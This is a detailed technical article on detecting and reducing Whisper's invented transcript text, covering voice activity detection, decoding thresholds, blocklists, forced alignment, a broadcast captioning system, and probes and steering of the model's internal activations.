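Most organisations that run Whisper don't retrain it, and even the best fine-tuned versions still invent some text. A deployed system therefore has to detect invented text as it runs, without a correct transcript. It can check the audio before Whisper transcribes it, the probabilities the decoder assigned to its tokens, the finished text, or how well the text matches the audio.

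### Checking for speech first

A voice activity detector estimates the probability that each short stretch of audio contains speech. The software passes only the stretches above a threshold, such as 0.5, to Whisper. This removes most of the silence that Whisper might otherwise have transcribed as words.

Speech detectors can disagree widely about the same audio. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of sound monitoring for assisted living, ran three detectors on real-world recordings. Silero found speech in 8.5% of the audio, WebRTC in 12.9% and CRDNN in 20.0%. The recordings were unlabelled, so it is unclear which was closest. In 138 windows, none of the three found any speech, yet Whisper wrote words for 94.9% of them, about two words per window on average. Any of the detectors, used as a filter, would have kept those windows from reaching Whisper.

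A speech detector can mistake noise for speech and pass it on to Whisper, which may then turn it into a sentence. It can also reject a quiet voice, as Silero did with most of the whispered speech that Mansoor and colleagues tested. Lowering the detector's threshold keeps more quiet speech but also lets through more noise. Lost speech is harder to notice than invented text because it leaves nothing in the transcript.

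### Whisper's own probabilities

Whisper's no-speech probability is another estimate of whether a window contains speech. OpenAI's software skips a window with a high no-speech probability only if the average log-probability of the tokens is also below −1, so text that the model invents with high confidence stays in the transcript.

The log-probability threshold of −1 is very lenient. The example in OpenAI's documentation page *Create transcription* is a correctly transcribed sentence about a beach. Its average log-probability is −0.29, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.75. The invented "Thank you." in the earlier worked example averaged −0.45, or about 0.64, which is also far above the threshold. A threshold strict enough to reject the invented phrase would also reject many correct transcripts of unclear speech.

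The two-part rule helps a little on long recordings. Radford and colleagues added their safeguards one at a time and measured the average word error rate on seven collections of such recordings. Adding this rule lowered the average from 10.6% to 10.2%.

### Compression and retries

A loop is easy to compress, because a compression program can replace each repeated stretch with a short reference to an earlier copy. Whisper's software uses this to detect loops:

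$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{bytes in the transcript}}{\text{bytes after compression}}$$

The usual limit is 2.4. The table applies the formula to copies of "Thanks for watching!" separated by spaces. The compression method is zlib, as in the code of vLLM, a program for running models on servers.

| Copies | Bytes in the text | Bytes after compression | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
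| 1 | 20 | 28 | 0.7 | Passes |
| 3 | 62 | 32 | 1.9 | Passes |
| 4 | 83 | 32 | 2.6 | Fails |
| 30 | 629 | 36 | 17.5 | Fails |

A short phrase that appears only once grows when compressed, because zlib adds a few bytes of its own and has no repetition to remove. The compression check therefore catches loops but misses a phrase that is invented only once. It also flags correct transcripts of a singer repeating a line many times.

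When a transcript fails this check or has an average log-probability below −1, OpenAI's software transcribes the audio again at a higher temperature, a method called temperature fallback. The temperature starts at zero and rises in steps of 0.2 until a transcript passes or the temperature reaches 1.0. Whisper's developers, quoted in the GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR*, said that by the time it reaches 1.0, the text is less likely to be in a loop but also less likely to be correct.

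In tests by Radford and colleagues, adding these retries to a search with five candidate transcripts did not change the word error rate on any of the seven collections. The search may already have prevented most of the loops that a retry would have fixed. Retries may matter more in software that keeps only one candidate.

The checks can also interfere with one another. An earlier version of OpenAI's code skipped the retries whenever the no-speech probability was high, treating the window as silent. But a later step kept the text if its tokens were probable enough. Repeated text produced over silence could therefore be neither retried nor deleted if its tokens had high probabilities. After a correction, reproduced in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, the code skips the retries only if the log-probability is also low.

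Fallback repairs one window at a time. To stop a loop from spreading to the next window, a developer can turn off the option that passes earlier text to the decoder. *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests doing this as a test. If the first invented phrase remains but the long repetition disappears, the earlier text was sustaining the loop. The developer still has to prevent the first phrase, for instance by adding a voice activity detector.

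Turning the option off usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In tests by Radford and colleagues, passing text between windows lowered the average error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%, but on one collection it raised the rate from 4.6% to 6.2%.

OpenAI's software also has a check, off by default, that uses the timing of individual words. According to the documentation site Mintlify, the check looks for words that are improbable or have an unusually short or long duration. If such words appear next to a silence longer than a chosen limit, the software skips the silence.

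### Software that leaves the safeguards out

These safeguards are part of OpenAI's program, not the Whisper model itself, so they can be missing when a company runs Whisper with other software. Zolkepli points out that vLLM has no settings for the no-speech, log-probability or compression thresholds, or for passing text between windows.

vLLM's published serving code decodes each chunk of audio once and returns the result. But its documentation, *Speech to Text APIs*, says that setting the temperature to zero enables automatic retries at higher temperatures, in the same words OpenAI uses for its own service.

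A developer can restore part of the protection because vLLM can return the average log-probability and the compression ratio with each segment. Another program can check these values and request a new transcript at a higher temperature. It can't run OpenAI's two-part test for silence, because vLLM does not return the no-speech probability. The missing setting for earlier text matters less, because vLLM transcribes each chunk without the previous one, so a loop can't spread that way. A list of requested features, copied by Good First Issue, includes a built-in voice activity detector to prevent hallucinations on background noise.

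Other services still let customers adjust these controls. Cloudflare, for example, lets customers of its hosted Whisper set the no-speech and compression thresholds and stop the model from using its earlier text as context. Anyone moving between services should therefore repeat the tests on silence, even if the model is the same.

### A television captioning system

*CAST* describes a captioning system that combines several checks. Warner Bros. Discovery put it into production in late August 2026 for English-language unscripted television. The system uses an unmodified Whisper large-v3, and most of its work is choosing which audio the model receives.

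The software first removes music and sound effects, then runs a voice activity detector with up to four settings. The strictest setting marks the start of speech when the probability of speech rises above 0.85, and requires the speech to last at least 0.3 seconds. The software rechecks the rejected audio with looser settings, ending with a threshold of 0.75 and a minimum length of 0.05 seconds, so faint dialogue that fails the strictest setting can still reach Whisper.

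If all four settings reject a stretch of audio, it has to pass three further tests. It must last between 0.3 and 20 seconds, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro must identify at least one intelligible word or part of a word, and Silero must detect at least a quarter of a second of speech. The developers added Silero partly because Gemini gave a different result on 1.6–2.6% of these stretches when they repeated the run.

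Whisper then transcribes the audio at temperature zero, and a loop detector searches each transcript for a phrase of up to 15 words repeated at least six times in a row, or a single character repeated at least five times. The minimum of six avoids flagging a speaker who says "no no no". For longer runs, the detector requires further evidence, such as an eighth copy or a loop that makes up at least 70% of the words.

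When the detector flags a transcript, the software returns to the audio instead of deleting the extra copies. It proceeds in this order:

1. It transcribes the whole window again with temperature fallback.
2. If the new transcript also loops, it cuts the audio near the estimated start of the loop and transcribes the two parts separately.
3. If either part still loops, it tries other cuts, moving back from the end one second at a time.
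4. If only the last second loops, it keeps the clean text before it. If no cut works, it keeps the original transcript.

Of the 9,001 segments, 55 were flagged. The first repair step produced text without a detectable loop for 37 of these. The other 18 needed 156 trial cuts in total, including 29 for one 95-second segment, so a repair, though rarely needed, can take much longer than ordinary transcription.

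The detector raised 55 flags, but nobody labelled the loops by hand, so it may have missed some or flagged real repetition. The 37 new transcripts passed only a test for loops, so some may still be wrong. The detector would not have flagged a phrase repeated three times or a single "thank you" over applause.

On 100 programmes, the whole system had a word error rate of 5.36%, compared with 6.99% for the WhisperX system it replaced. It missed 19.1 words per thousand, down from 28.8, and inserted 17.4, down from 19.1. On three public collections of interviews, earnings calls and podcasts, it missed 11 to 12 fewer words per thousand than the WhisperX system but inserted 3 to 7 more. The developers did not switch the parts off one at a time, so they can't say how much the detector or the loop repair contributed.

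### Blocklists and base rates

A blocklist contains phrases that Whisper is known to invent. Barański and colleagues built theirs from Whisper's output on non-speech audio. They kept phrases that appeared more than four times and had a log-probability below −10 under their n-gram model.

The blocklist includes "Thanks for watching", which scores −13.3, but omits "Thank you", which scores −9.2 and is the phrase Whisper invents most often. The researchers left out common phrases like this because deleting every occurrence would remove a lot of real speech.

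Zolkepli's much larger and less cautious lexicon matched 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on recordings without detected speech, but also about 20% on clips with speech. Most clips in ordinary use contain speech, so a system using this lexicon would flag many of them.

Suppose that a system processes 10,000 clips and that 5% of them contain no speech. If Whisper writes something for every clip, the blocklist flags 268 of the 500 speech-free clips (53.6%) and 1,900 of the 9,500 clips with speech (20%). The share of flags that fall on speech-free clips is

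$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.536}{0.05 \times 0.536 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{268}{268 + 1{,}900} \approx 12\%$$

Only about one in eight of the clips that the blocklist flags actually contains no speech. The blocklist is much more reliable if a voice activity detector first picks out the clips that probably contain no speech.

| Share of checked clips without speech | Share of flags on clips without speech |
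|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 96% |

The 20% probably overstates the problem for ordinary recordings. Zolkepli's clips come from a collection built largely from audio that had made recognisers fail, and some of the matches on speech clips may be text the recogniser invented. If only 2% of ordinary speech clips matched, 41% of the flags would still fall on clips with speech. Zolkepli therefore recommends using a blocklist only on audio already known to be blank.

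### Comparing the words with the sound

A blocklist containing "thank you" flags the phrase whether or not anybody said it. Forced alignment can help determine whether the words were spoken. It uses a separate model, such as the CTC recogniser wav2vec2, to find the most likely position in the audio of each sound in the transcript. Invented words should fit the audio poorly. Some sounds may receive a very low probability, or a short syllable may stretch over several seconds of noise.

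Barański and colleagues used this to confirm matches with their blocklist before removing them. There is no standard threshold, because faint or heavily accented speech can also fit poorly. A single invented word can pass the check if a similar sound is nearby.

CAST uses alignment to look for missing words. If the last word takes up an unusually large part of a segment, Whisper may have stopped too early, so CAST adds silence to the end of the audio and transcribes it again.

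Another check is to run a second recogniser and measure how much the two transcripts differ. Researchers treat one transcript as correct and calculate the word error rate of the other. Barański and colleagues chose the clips for *HALAS* this way, averaging the rate over every pair of recognisers. They removed loops first because one long loop could outweigh every other difference.

When different models' transcripts of a clip disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't identify the type of error. Even among the clips with the strongest disagreement, large-v3 had invented text in only 23.8%. In the rest, the differences came from mishearings, missing words or text invented by another model.

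Agreement between two models does not show that their transcripts are right. Thirteen invented words and phrases appeared in the output of all seven models. OpenAI's own versions of Whisper produced particularly similar inventions, so one version is a poor check on another. NVIDIA's Parakeet differed most from the rest and would probably be a more useful check. Running a second model on everything can double the computation, so it makes more sense to run it only on segments that a less demanding check has flagged.

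### How well do the safeguards work?

Barański and colleagues compared several safeguards on the same 80 short clips of speech. They added between 1 and 30 seconds of other sounds before the speech, after it, or both, using sounds that had not gone into building the blocklist. Whisper had transcribed the original clips correctly, so a perfect safeguard would bring the word error rate back to zero.

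| Safeguard | Word error rate, sounds around the speech | Word error rate, sounds also overlapping it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| WebRTC voice activity detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Skipping silences over 20 seconds near suspicious words | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| Loop removal and blocklist | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero voice activity detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Silero, loop removal and blocklist | 6.5% | 9.4% |

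Without a safeguard, Whisper made more errors than there were spoken words. The two voice activity detectors performed very differently, so the choice of detector matters as much as the decision to use one. Loop removal and the blocklist worked well without changing the audio, although invented sentences missing from the list could still get through. Adding them to the Silero detector helped only a little, but they can catch errors when it mistakes other sounds for speech.

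The test favoured Silero because the speech had about eight times the power of the added sounds. Silero might have deleted much more speech if the voices had been whispered or distant. Barański and colleagues kept the temperature at zero, so they did not test temperature fallback.

In a related experiment, they increased the number of candidate transcripts kept from one to five, and the share of files with a detected hallucination rose from 19.5% to 28.2%. Judging by the published percentages, loops affected about 15% of files in both cases, while the share with blocklisted phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. A search over several candidates favours text that is probable as a whole, which may be why it produces more stock phrases. Radford and colleagues introduced the method to reduce loops, so its benefit may depend on the recordings.

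The text-based checks are much weaker when Whisper adds a word or two to real speech. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested these checks on large-v3's transcripts of the annotated earnings calls. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen transcript with an invention gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen transcript without one. Random guessing would give 50%.

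| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Characters per second of audio | 68.2% |
| How improbable a language model finds the text | 66.0% |
| Forced-alignment confidence | 60.8% |
| Match with a blocklist | 53.8% |
| Share of very common words | 50.9% |
| Repeated five-word sequences | 50.3% |

Repetition was almost useless as a warning sign here because Large-v3 looped in only 18 of the 3,611 annotated clips. The blocklist's phrases were good signs of invented text, except that speakers on the calls also said many of them. Its AUC rose to 77.6% when the researchers counted only phrases that were missing from the correct transcript.

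Combining the signals helped, but not enough. The researchers measured the combined detectors by their F1 score, which is high only if most flags are right (precision) and the detector finds most of the inventions (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best tested combination of text signals reached 37.7%. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model that received only the transcript, reached 32.8%. A detector based on Whisper's no-speech probability, average log-probability and compression ratio reached 23.6%.

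The published results for other detectors imply that about 15% of the test clips contained an invention. A program that flagged every clip would therefore have a precision of 15%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 26%. The detector built from Whisper's own three values did slightly worse on these recordings. These values can still be useful for silence and long loops, which the earnings calls rarely contained. Detectors that use the model's internal activations do better on short inventions within speech.

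### Testing a model before release

Some checks need a correct transcript, which makes them suitable for choosing a model but not for monitoring it in use. Frieske and Shi designed one that looks for hidden weaknesses by disturbing the audio slightly. It works as follows:

1. Transcribe a set of recordings and select those with a word error rate below 30%.
2. Add one second of loud random noise to the start of each selected recording and transcribe it again.
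3. Select the new transcripts with an error rate above 30%.
4. Count a transcript as a hallucination if its similarity in meaning to the correct one is below 0.2, where identical texts score 1, and a language model finds the text fluent.
5. Compare this count with the number of hallucinations on the original recordings.

A small recogniser trained on many recordings that each had a different wrong transcript had a word error rate of 8.5% on clean audiobooks, close to the 7.3% of one trained on correct data. Adding noise made the first model hallucinate more often but had little effect on the second.

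Noise throughout the recording mostly caused mishearings, while noise at the start caused invented text. Comparing transcripts from before and after noise is added can miss a model that already hallucinates often. The recogniser trained on a few wrong transcripts repeated over many recordings invented text with and without the noise, so the developer has to check the original number of hallucinations as well as the increase.

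The same noise was too weak to reveal the problem on Common Voice, a collection that volunteers recorded on their own equipment, because those recordings were already noisy. A developer would therefore have to adjust the noise to suit the audio the system will receive. Frieske and Shi also chose their limits by inspecting their own results, so another model may need different ones.

### An order of checks

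The cheap checks should come first, with the expensive ones reserved for doubtful segments. A reasonable order for a system built on Whisper is:

1. **Before release,** run the noise test, and add clips of silence, music and quiet speech from the places where people will use the system.
2. **Before transcription,** run a voice activity detector with a permissive threshold, and keep the rejected audio so that a second pass can examine it.
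3. **During transcription,** use temperature fallback, and stop passing text between windows if loops spread.
4. **After transcription,** check every segment for loops and for too many characters per second. Apply the blocklist only where the detector found little or no speech.
5. **For flagged segments,** use forced alignment or a different kind of recogniser, and let a person listen if the decision matters.

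What the system should do with a flagged passage depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that the passage is invented, deleting it makes sense only when

$$p \times \text{cost of keeping an invention} > (1-p) \times \text{cost of deleting real speech}$$

In the earlier example, *p* was about 0.12 with the blocklist alone, so deleting a phrase would be justified only if an invented phrase did more than seven times as much harm as a lost one. When 90% of the checked clips contained no speech, *p* was 0.96, and deleting would be justified unless a lost phrase did at least 24 times as much harm as an invented one.

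For professional captioners, missing text is usually worse than extra text. According to the CAST paper, an editor can remove extra words on sight but has to listen to the recording to recover missing ones. In a blind comparison on 35 programmes, editors needed 222 minutes per hour of television with CAST and 254 with WhisperX. CAST also made fewer errors of other kinds, so the missing words can't account for the whole difference.

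A deaf viewer can't listen for missing words, and neither can a doctor if the company has deleted the recording. In a medical appointment, an invented symptom or a whispered "no" that the system deletes could lead to the wrong treatment. A system used for captioning or medical transcription should keep the audio long enough to be checked, and mark doubtful passages as uncertain instead of silently deleting them.

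## Does the model register that nothing was said, and can a monitor read it?

When Whisper transcribes jackhammer noise as "thank you", the transcript looks the same as if somebody had said it. The model's activations may still differ between the two cases. If they do, a monitor that reads them could catch invented text that looks ordinary in the transcript.

### What a probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. Researchers run the model on labelled clips, such as speech and non-speech, and record the list of numbers *h* that one layer produces for each clip. They then fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score

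$$w \cdot h + b$$

is positive for one label and negative for the other. In Whisper large-v3, *h* has 1,280 numbers, so reading a probe takes 1,280 multiplications, which is negligible next to the cost of transcription.

If a probe works on new clips, the layer contains information that separates the labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews reasons not to conclude much more. The probe is trained separately from the model, so the model may not use that information. Even a network with random weights preserves much of its input, which a probe can pick up. A probe can also memorise its training examples. One check is to retrain it on shuffled labels and see how much of its accuracy remains.

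These cautions matter especially for silence. Even a sound-level meter can distinguish a quiet room from somebody talking, so Whisper's activations very likely differ between the two as well. A difference would be more informative if it persisted while the decoder wrote invented words, or if altering it changed those words.

### Speech and non-speech inside the recogniser

Glazer and colleagues tested whether large-v3's decoder activations differ between speech and other sounds. They collected 400 speech clips and 400 clips of noise, music and other sounds, concentrating on sounds that the model had transcribed as coherent words. They probed the decoder's state at the last token of each transcript. From layer 10 to layer 28, the probes classified every test clip correctly, and at layer 31 they scored 99.17%. So the model's activations still separated noise from speech even when it wrote fluent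 text for noise.

The test was small. A score of 99.17% could mean one error in 120 clips or two in 240, and even a perfect score on 240 clips is consistent with a true error rate of about 1%. The probe may also have sorted the clips partly by their transcripts, because the decoder's state at the last token depends on the text it has produced as well as the sound, and "thank you" differs from a sentence in an audiobook.

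Żuławski, who develops speech recognisers, examined the same question in three articles about a different model, an unnamed encoder-decoder recogniser for dozens of languages. Each of its encoder vectors contains 1,792 numbers. Żuławski had already reduced the model's hallucinations in several ways, including training on non-speech audio, but it still invented text for some clips.

The first article, *Where Do AED Hallucinations Come From?*, sets out two cases. In Case A, the encoder separates speech from non-speech, but the decoder does not use this distinction. In Case B, the encoder does not separate them. Word error rate can't distinguish the two cases because the invented text would be the same in both.

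Żuławski probed 1,500 speech clips and 1,500 non-speech clips, averaging each encoder layer's vectors over the length of the clip. The probe distinguished the two groups with 99.9% to 100% accuracy in every layer, including the first. That counts strongly against Case B for this model. But most of the non-speech clips were pure silence and the speech was ordinary English, so loudness alone might have separated most of them. Crowd noise, background conversations and music with lyrics fell between the two groups.

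*AED Hallucinations - The Decoder Knows Too* used harder clips. The non-speech came from recordings with long pauses and background noise, and Żuławski kept only clips for which the model had written something. A probe on the decoder's activations flagged 458 of 463 invented transcripts in new clips and wrongly flagged 6 of 799 real ones. Żuławski listened to the 11 errors and judged that 10 were mislabelled. Rechecking only the errors can raise the probe's score but not lower it, because nobody listened again to the 1,251 clips on which the probe and the label agreed.

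Most of the invented transcripts were only one to three words long, so the probe could have learnt to recognise short transcripts. Żuławski retrained it on the first word of each transcript, and accuracy in the last decoder layer fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%. With clips of similar duration, it was 96.9%. In some cases the decoder's state already contained evidence of an invention at the opening markers, before the first word, so a monitor could in principle stop the transcript before it starts.

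Whisper already calculates a no-speech probability at that point. The decoder applies fixed weights to its final state and compares the resulting score with those of all other tokens, so the measure is close to a linear probe that OpenAI trained along with the model. It works much less well than the probes above, perhaps because OpenAI trained it on web data in which some music and silence had captions. Glazer and Żuławski trained their probes on clips labelled for the purpose.

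### Does the decoder use the difference?

Żuławski tested this in *AED Hallucinations - Causal Intervention* by changing the encoder's activations and watching what the decoder wrote. Let *a* be an activation vector at the chosen layer and *ŵ* the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The average positions of speech and non-speech along that direction are μ_sp and μ_ns. The altered vector is

$$a' = a + \alpha\,(\mu_{sp} - \mu_{ns})\,\hat{w}$$

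A negative α moves the clip away from speech. Żuławski set α to −3.2 × (1 − *t*), where *t* is the clip's position on a scale from 0 for typical non-speech to 1 for typical speech. A clip halfway along the scale gets an α of −1.6, and a clip of clear speech is almost unchanged.

Without steering, about 35 of 100 new non-speech clips had invented text, and steering removed the text from 18 of them. It changed the transcript of only one of 100 speech clips, removing an "And". The formula leaves clear speech almost untouched, so the speech result is less impressive than it looks.

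The shift was also very large, up to 3.2 times the distance between the two averages, so it might have stopped the decoder from producing text by corrupting its input. But when Żuławski shifted non-speech clips towards speech by the same amount, several silent clips produced text, including one with more than a hundred repetitions of "I'm". Corruption alone would be unlikely to remove text in one direction and produce it in the other, though the long runs of repeated text suggest that such a large shift also disrupts the decoder.

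The decoder uses the difference, but not reliably enough to stop every time. It responded to the difference in this experiment, and the model stayed silent on about 65 of the 100 clips without any help. Żuławski concludes that the results confirm Case A, but Case A as first stated had the decoder ignoring the difference. The encoder hadn't mistaken the 18 silenced clips for speech, since all of them lay close to typical non-speech.

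These findings are compatible with Whisper having learnt from captions to write credits over music, since it could learn that only if its activations separated music from speech. But a model trained on clean captions would presumably separate them too, so the probes can't show where the invented text comes from.

### Perfect transcripts and bad ones

Invented text in meeting transcripts or medical notes is harder for a monitor to detect, because it often appears next to real words. Glazer and colleagues tried to detect such failures with a second probe. They took clips that the model had transcribed perfectly and clips with its highest word error rates, matched the two groups for transcript length, and read the decoder's state at the end-of-text token. The best layer separated the groups with 93.4% accuracy on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on Common Voice. For Qwen2-Audio, the best figures were 70.2%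 and 83.6%.

Glazer and colleagues call the bad transcripts hallucinations, but they chose the 200 with the highest error rates, whatever the kind of error. Atwany and colleagues count phonetic errors separately from hallucinations. Glazer's bad group may well have included many mishearings and misspelt names, so the probe detected that a transcription had gone wrong, which is useful, but not necessarily that the model had invented something.

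The task is also easier than monitoring would be, because the design leaves out all the transcripts with only a few errors. The probe had fewer than 300 training clips and 1,280 numbers for each, so it could fit almost any labels perfectly, and it did reach 100% accuracy on those clips. The evidence is therefore its accuracy on at most 120 test clips, at the best of the decoder's 32 layers.

Transcripts with low word error rates can also contain invented text. Barański and colleagues found inventions in earnings-call transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen. They also trained an end-of-text probe on human annotations instead of error rates, and tested it on 745 clips from calls that were not in its training data. It flagged 49.1% of the transcripts with inventions, and 57.8% of its flags were right, for an F1 score of 53.1%. Its accuracy was 87.1%, compared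 with about 85% for a program that flagged nothing.

### Activations compared with text

Jasiński and colleagues used the same annotations of large-v3's output to compare three kinds of detector. The first combined measures of the text, and the second used a language model to judge it. The third fed the decoder's activations at every token, in order, to a small recurrent network that outputs the probability that the text was invented.

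The table gives the best F1 score with a correct transcript, which is missing in live use, and without one.

| Detector | With a correct transcript | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Text measures | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Language-model judge | 58.7% | 32.8% |
| Decoder activations | – | 62.1% |
| Text measures and activations combined | 68.3% | – |

The activations were almost as informative as a comparison with the correct transcript. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 49.3% with a general prompt and 58.7% when the researchers gave it a list of phrases that Whisper tends to invent and ten annotated examples.

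Combining text measures with activations mainly reduced false alarms. Of the combined detector's flags, 71.0% were right, compared with 54.4% for text alone and 58.1% for activations alone. But the combined detector needs the correct transcript, so it can help evaluate a model but can't monitor one in live use. Jasiński and colleagues don't report a version that combines activations with only the text measures available in live use.

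All three kinds of detector caught the same 39% of the inventions, usually the ones several words long. None of them caught another 12%, nearly always single words such as "was" or "the". The activation detector did best on clips longer than eight seconds, where it found 75% of the inventions.

In ordinary use, most of the detector's flags would still be wrong. About 15% of the test clips contained inventions, and the published scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged 8.4% of the others. At a rate of 1.5%, the minimum for large-v3 across all the calls, 150 out of 10,000 clips would contain an invention. The detector would find 100 of them and wrongly flag about 830 other clips, so only about one flag in nine would be right. The false alarm rate may be lower on easier audio, since the researchers chose difficult clips. Even so, the detector is better suited to choosing clips for a second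 check than to deleting text.

### Steering the encoder with sparse features

Some researchers have tried to correct Whisper by changing its activations as it runs. This is difficult partly because each number in an activation vector usually helps represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector as a much longer list of mostly zeros, then rebuilds the original from that list. Researchers hope that each entry will represent one thing. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds, and found entries that responded to laughter or sneezing.

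Aparin and colleagues then used these autoencoders to reduce hallucination in large-v3. For this model, each vector of 1,280 numbers becomes a list of 10,240, of which exactly 50 are not zero. The method works as follows:

1. Run Whisper on about 62,000 training clips of noise and other sounds, and label each clip by whether OpenAI's two-part rule keeps or discards the transcript.
2. Average each clip's sparse list over time, and train a linear classifier to predict the label.
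3. Select the ten entries to which the classifier gives the most weight.
4. During transcription, shift those entries in the direction that the classifier associates with a discarded transcript.
5. Rebuild the ordinary vector from the altered list and pass it on through the model.

With *z* for the sparse list and *z̄* for the typical size of each entry, the shift in step 4 is

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar{z}$$

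Here *s* is +1 or −1 for the ten chosen entries and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and α sets the strength. At the last layer, the researchers used α = 5, so each chosen entry moved by five times its typical size.

The classifier in step 2 predicts which non-speech clips will get past Whisper's filter, whereas the earlier probes predicted which clips contain speech. It performed worse than those probes, with an AUC of about 80% on new clips, averaged over the encoder's layers.

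The table shows what steering did to large-v3. "Kept" means the share of non-speech clips that the two-part rule failed to reject.

| Change to the encoder | Kept | Word error rate, clean audiobooks | Word error rate, harder audiobooks | Character error rate, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 10.54% |
| Ordinary activations, last layer | 82.37% | 4.11% | 6.73% | 14.21% |
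| Sparse features, last layer | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 39.27% |
| Sparse features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 66.24% |

The second row shows a simpler method, which adds the average difference between rejected and accepted clips to the ordinary activations. It barely helped, while sparse features worked much better. Changing only the last layer gave nearly all the benefit. Steering layer 26 as well reduced the rate by less than two percentage points but made English transcription clearly worse.

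Neither version would be usable for Mandarin. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders distort Mandarin because their training data included no Chinese speech. Even rebuilding the vectors without steering raised the Mandarin error rate to 21.05%, averaged over the layers tested. Changing the ten entries also makes transcripts of real Mandarin speech worse, which complicates the claim that those entries represent hallucination. Shifting ten random entries by the same amount would show how much of the effect depends on these particular ones.

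Too much steering can break a model while making it look safe on non-speech audio. In *AudioSAE*, moderate steering of Whisper-small cut the share of non-speech clips accepted as speech from 37% to 11%, and raised the word error rate on clean audiobooks only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength cut the share to about 1% but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

### Removing a direction from the decoder

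*Hallucination Space Projection*, the method that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* introduces, changes the decoder instead. It needs no autoencoder and works as follows:

1. Run Whisper on 1,200 clips of environmental sounds, and record the decoder's states at one layer.
2. Separate the clips that produced text from those that Whisper correctly rejected.
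3. Pair clips from the two groups and subtract their states.
4. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to pick out the few directions that account for most of these differences.
5. During transcription, remove the part of each decoder state that lies along those directions.
6. Discard the transcript if the new no-speech probability exceeds 0.6.

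If the rows of *B* are the chosen directions, step 5 is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

If a state is just two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction to be removed lies along the first axis, full removal (α = 1) leaves (0, 4). For large-v3, the researchers removed four directions from the 1,280-dimensional state at decoder layer 28.

Removing the directions for every clip lowered the hallucination rate from 31.31% to 2.44%, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections. A gated version first transcribes each clip normally. If the no-speech probability reaches a low threshold (0.05 for large-v3), it transcribes the clip again with the directions removed. This version lowered the average rate to 3.74%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 86.88% and 27.33% for sparse features, because the two studies count hallucinations differently.

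For large-v3, the researchers also tested WhisperX, which uses a voice activity detector. The last two columns give the share of audiobook clips that each method wrongly rejected as non-speech.

| Method | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, harder | Speech rejected, clean | Speech rejected, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified large-v3 | 47.2% | 4.06% | 5.87% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
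| Projection on every clip | 0.85% | 12.95% | 13.13% | 10.50% | 11.47% |
| Gated projection | 4.09% | 6.17% | 6.57% | 2.86% | 1.40% |
| WhisperX | 5.24% | 2.67% | 4.74% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Applying projection to every clip rejected more than a tenth of the speech, which is too much for most uses. Gating reduced that loss considerably, but WhisperX had almost as low a hallucination rate and rejected no speech. Gated projection also did worse in the medium model, where it rejected 9.97% of the harder audiobook clips. On this evidence, a developer who can add a voice activity detector has little reason to prefer projection, although audiobooks are an easy test for such a detector.

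Both interventions are evidence that the activations influence whether Whisper treats a clip as speech. They are weaker evidence that the decoder would stop writing by itself, because a transcript counts as suppressed even if the decoder wrote it and the surrounding software then discarded it. In the projection study, for instance, the intervention affected environmental sounds mainly by raising the no-speech probability above the limit.

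A signal that a probe can read cannot always be used to correct the model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected hallucinations in text language models but that the steering it tested had no effect.

### What a deployed system can use

Anyone who runs Whisper from its published weights can read or change its activations if the serving software exposes them. A probe adds almost no computation, while gated projection has to decode some clips twice. The developer has to retrain the probe for each version of the model because the activations differ.

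Training labels are easy to obtain for silence and noise, but labelling invented text within speech requires people to listen to the audio. To annotate earnings calls, Barański and colleagues paid ten annotators. Two of them checked each clip independently, and a third settled disagreements.

They also found that a classifier built on text measures worked about as well on a recogniser whose output it had never trained on. Its average AUC was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when it trained on that recogniser's own output. Developers could therefore avoid annotating the output of every new model. However, some of the measures, including word error rate, need a correct transcript, so the classifier is only useful for testing.

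Probes can also fail on unfamiliar sounds. When Aparin and colleagues trained their classifier only on the noise recordings in MUSAN, it had an AUC of 57% on city noise, barely better than guessing. Training it on all their sound collections raised the AUC on the same clips to 80%, or 87% with the sparse features. The directions in the projection study carried over better, from one collection of environmental sounds to two others. A developer should still include sounds from the place of use, such as hold music or hospital equipment, in the training data.

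Barański and colleagues tested whether probes trained on the earnings calls also worked on speech with added non-speech sounds. Their best probe, which combined three decoder layers, scored an F1 of 77.3% on the new clips and 56.1% on the calls. The published figures imply that about 46% of the new clips produced invented text, so flagging every clip would have scored about 63% on that set, compared with about 26% on the calls. The probe therefore improved on this baseline by more on the calls.

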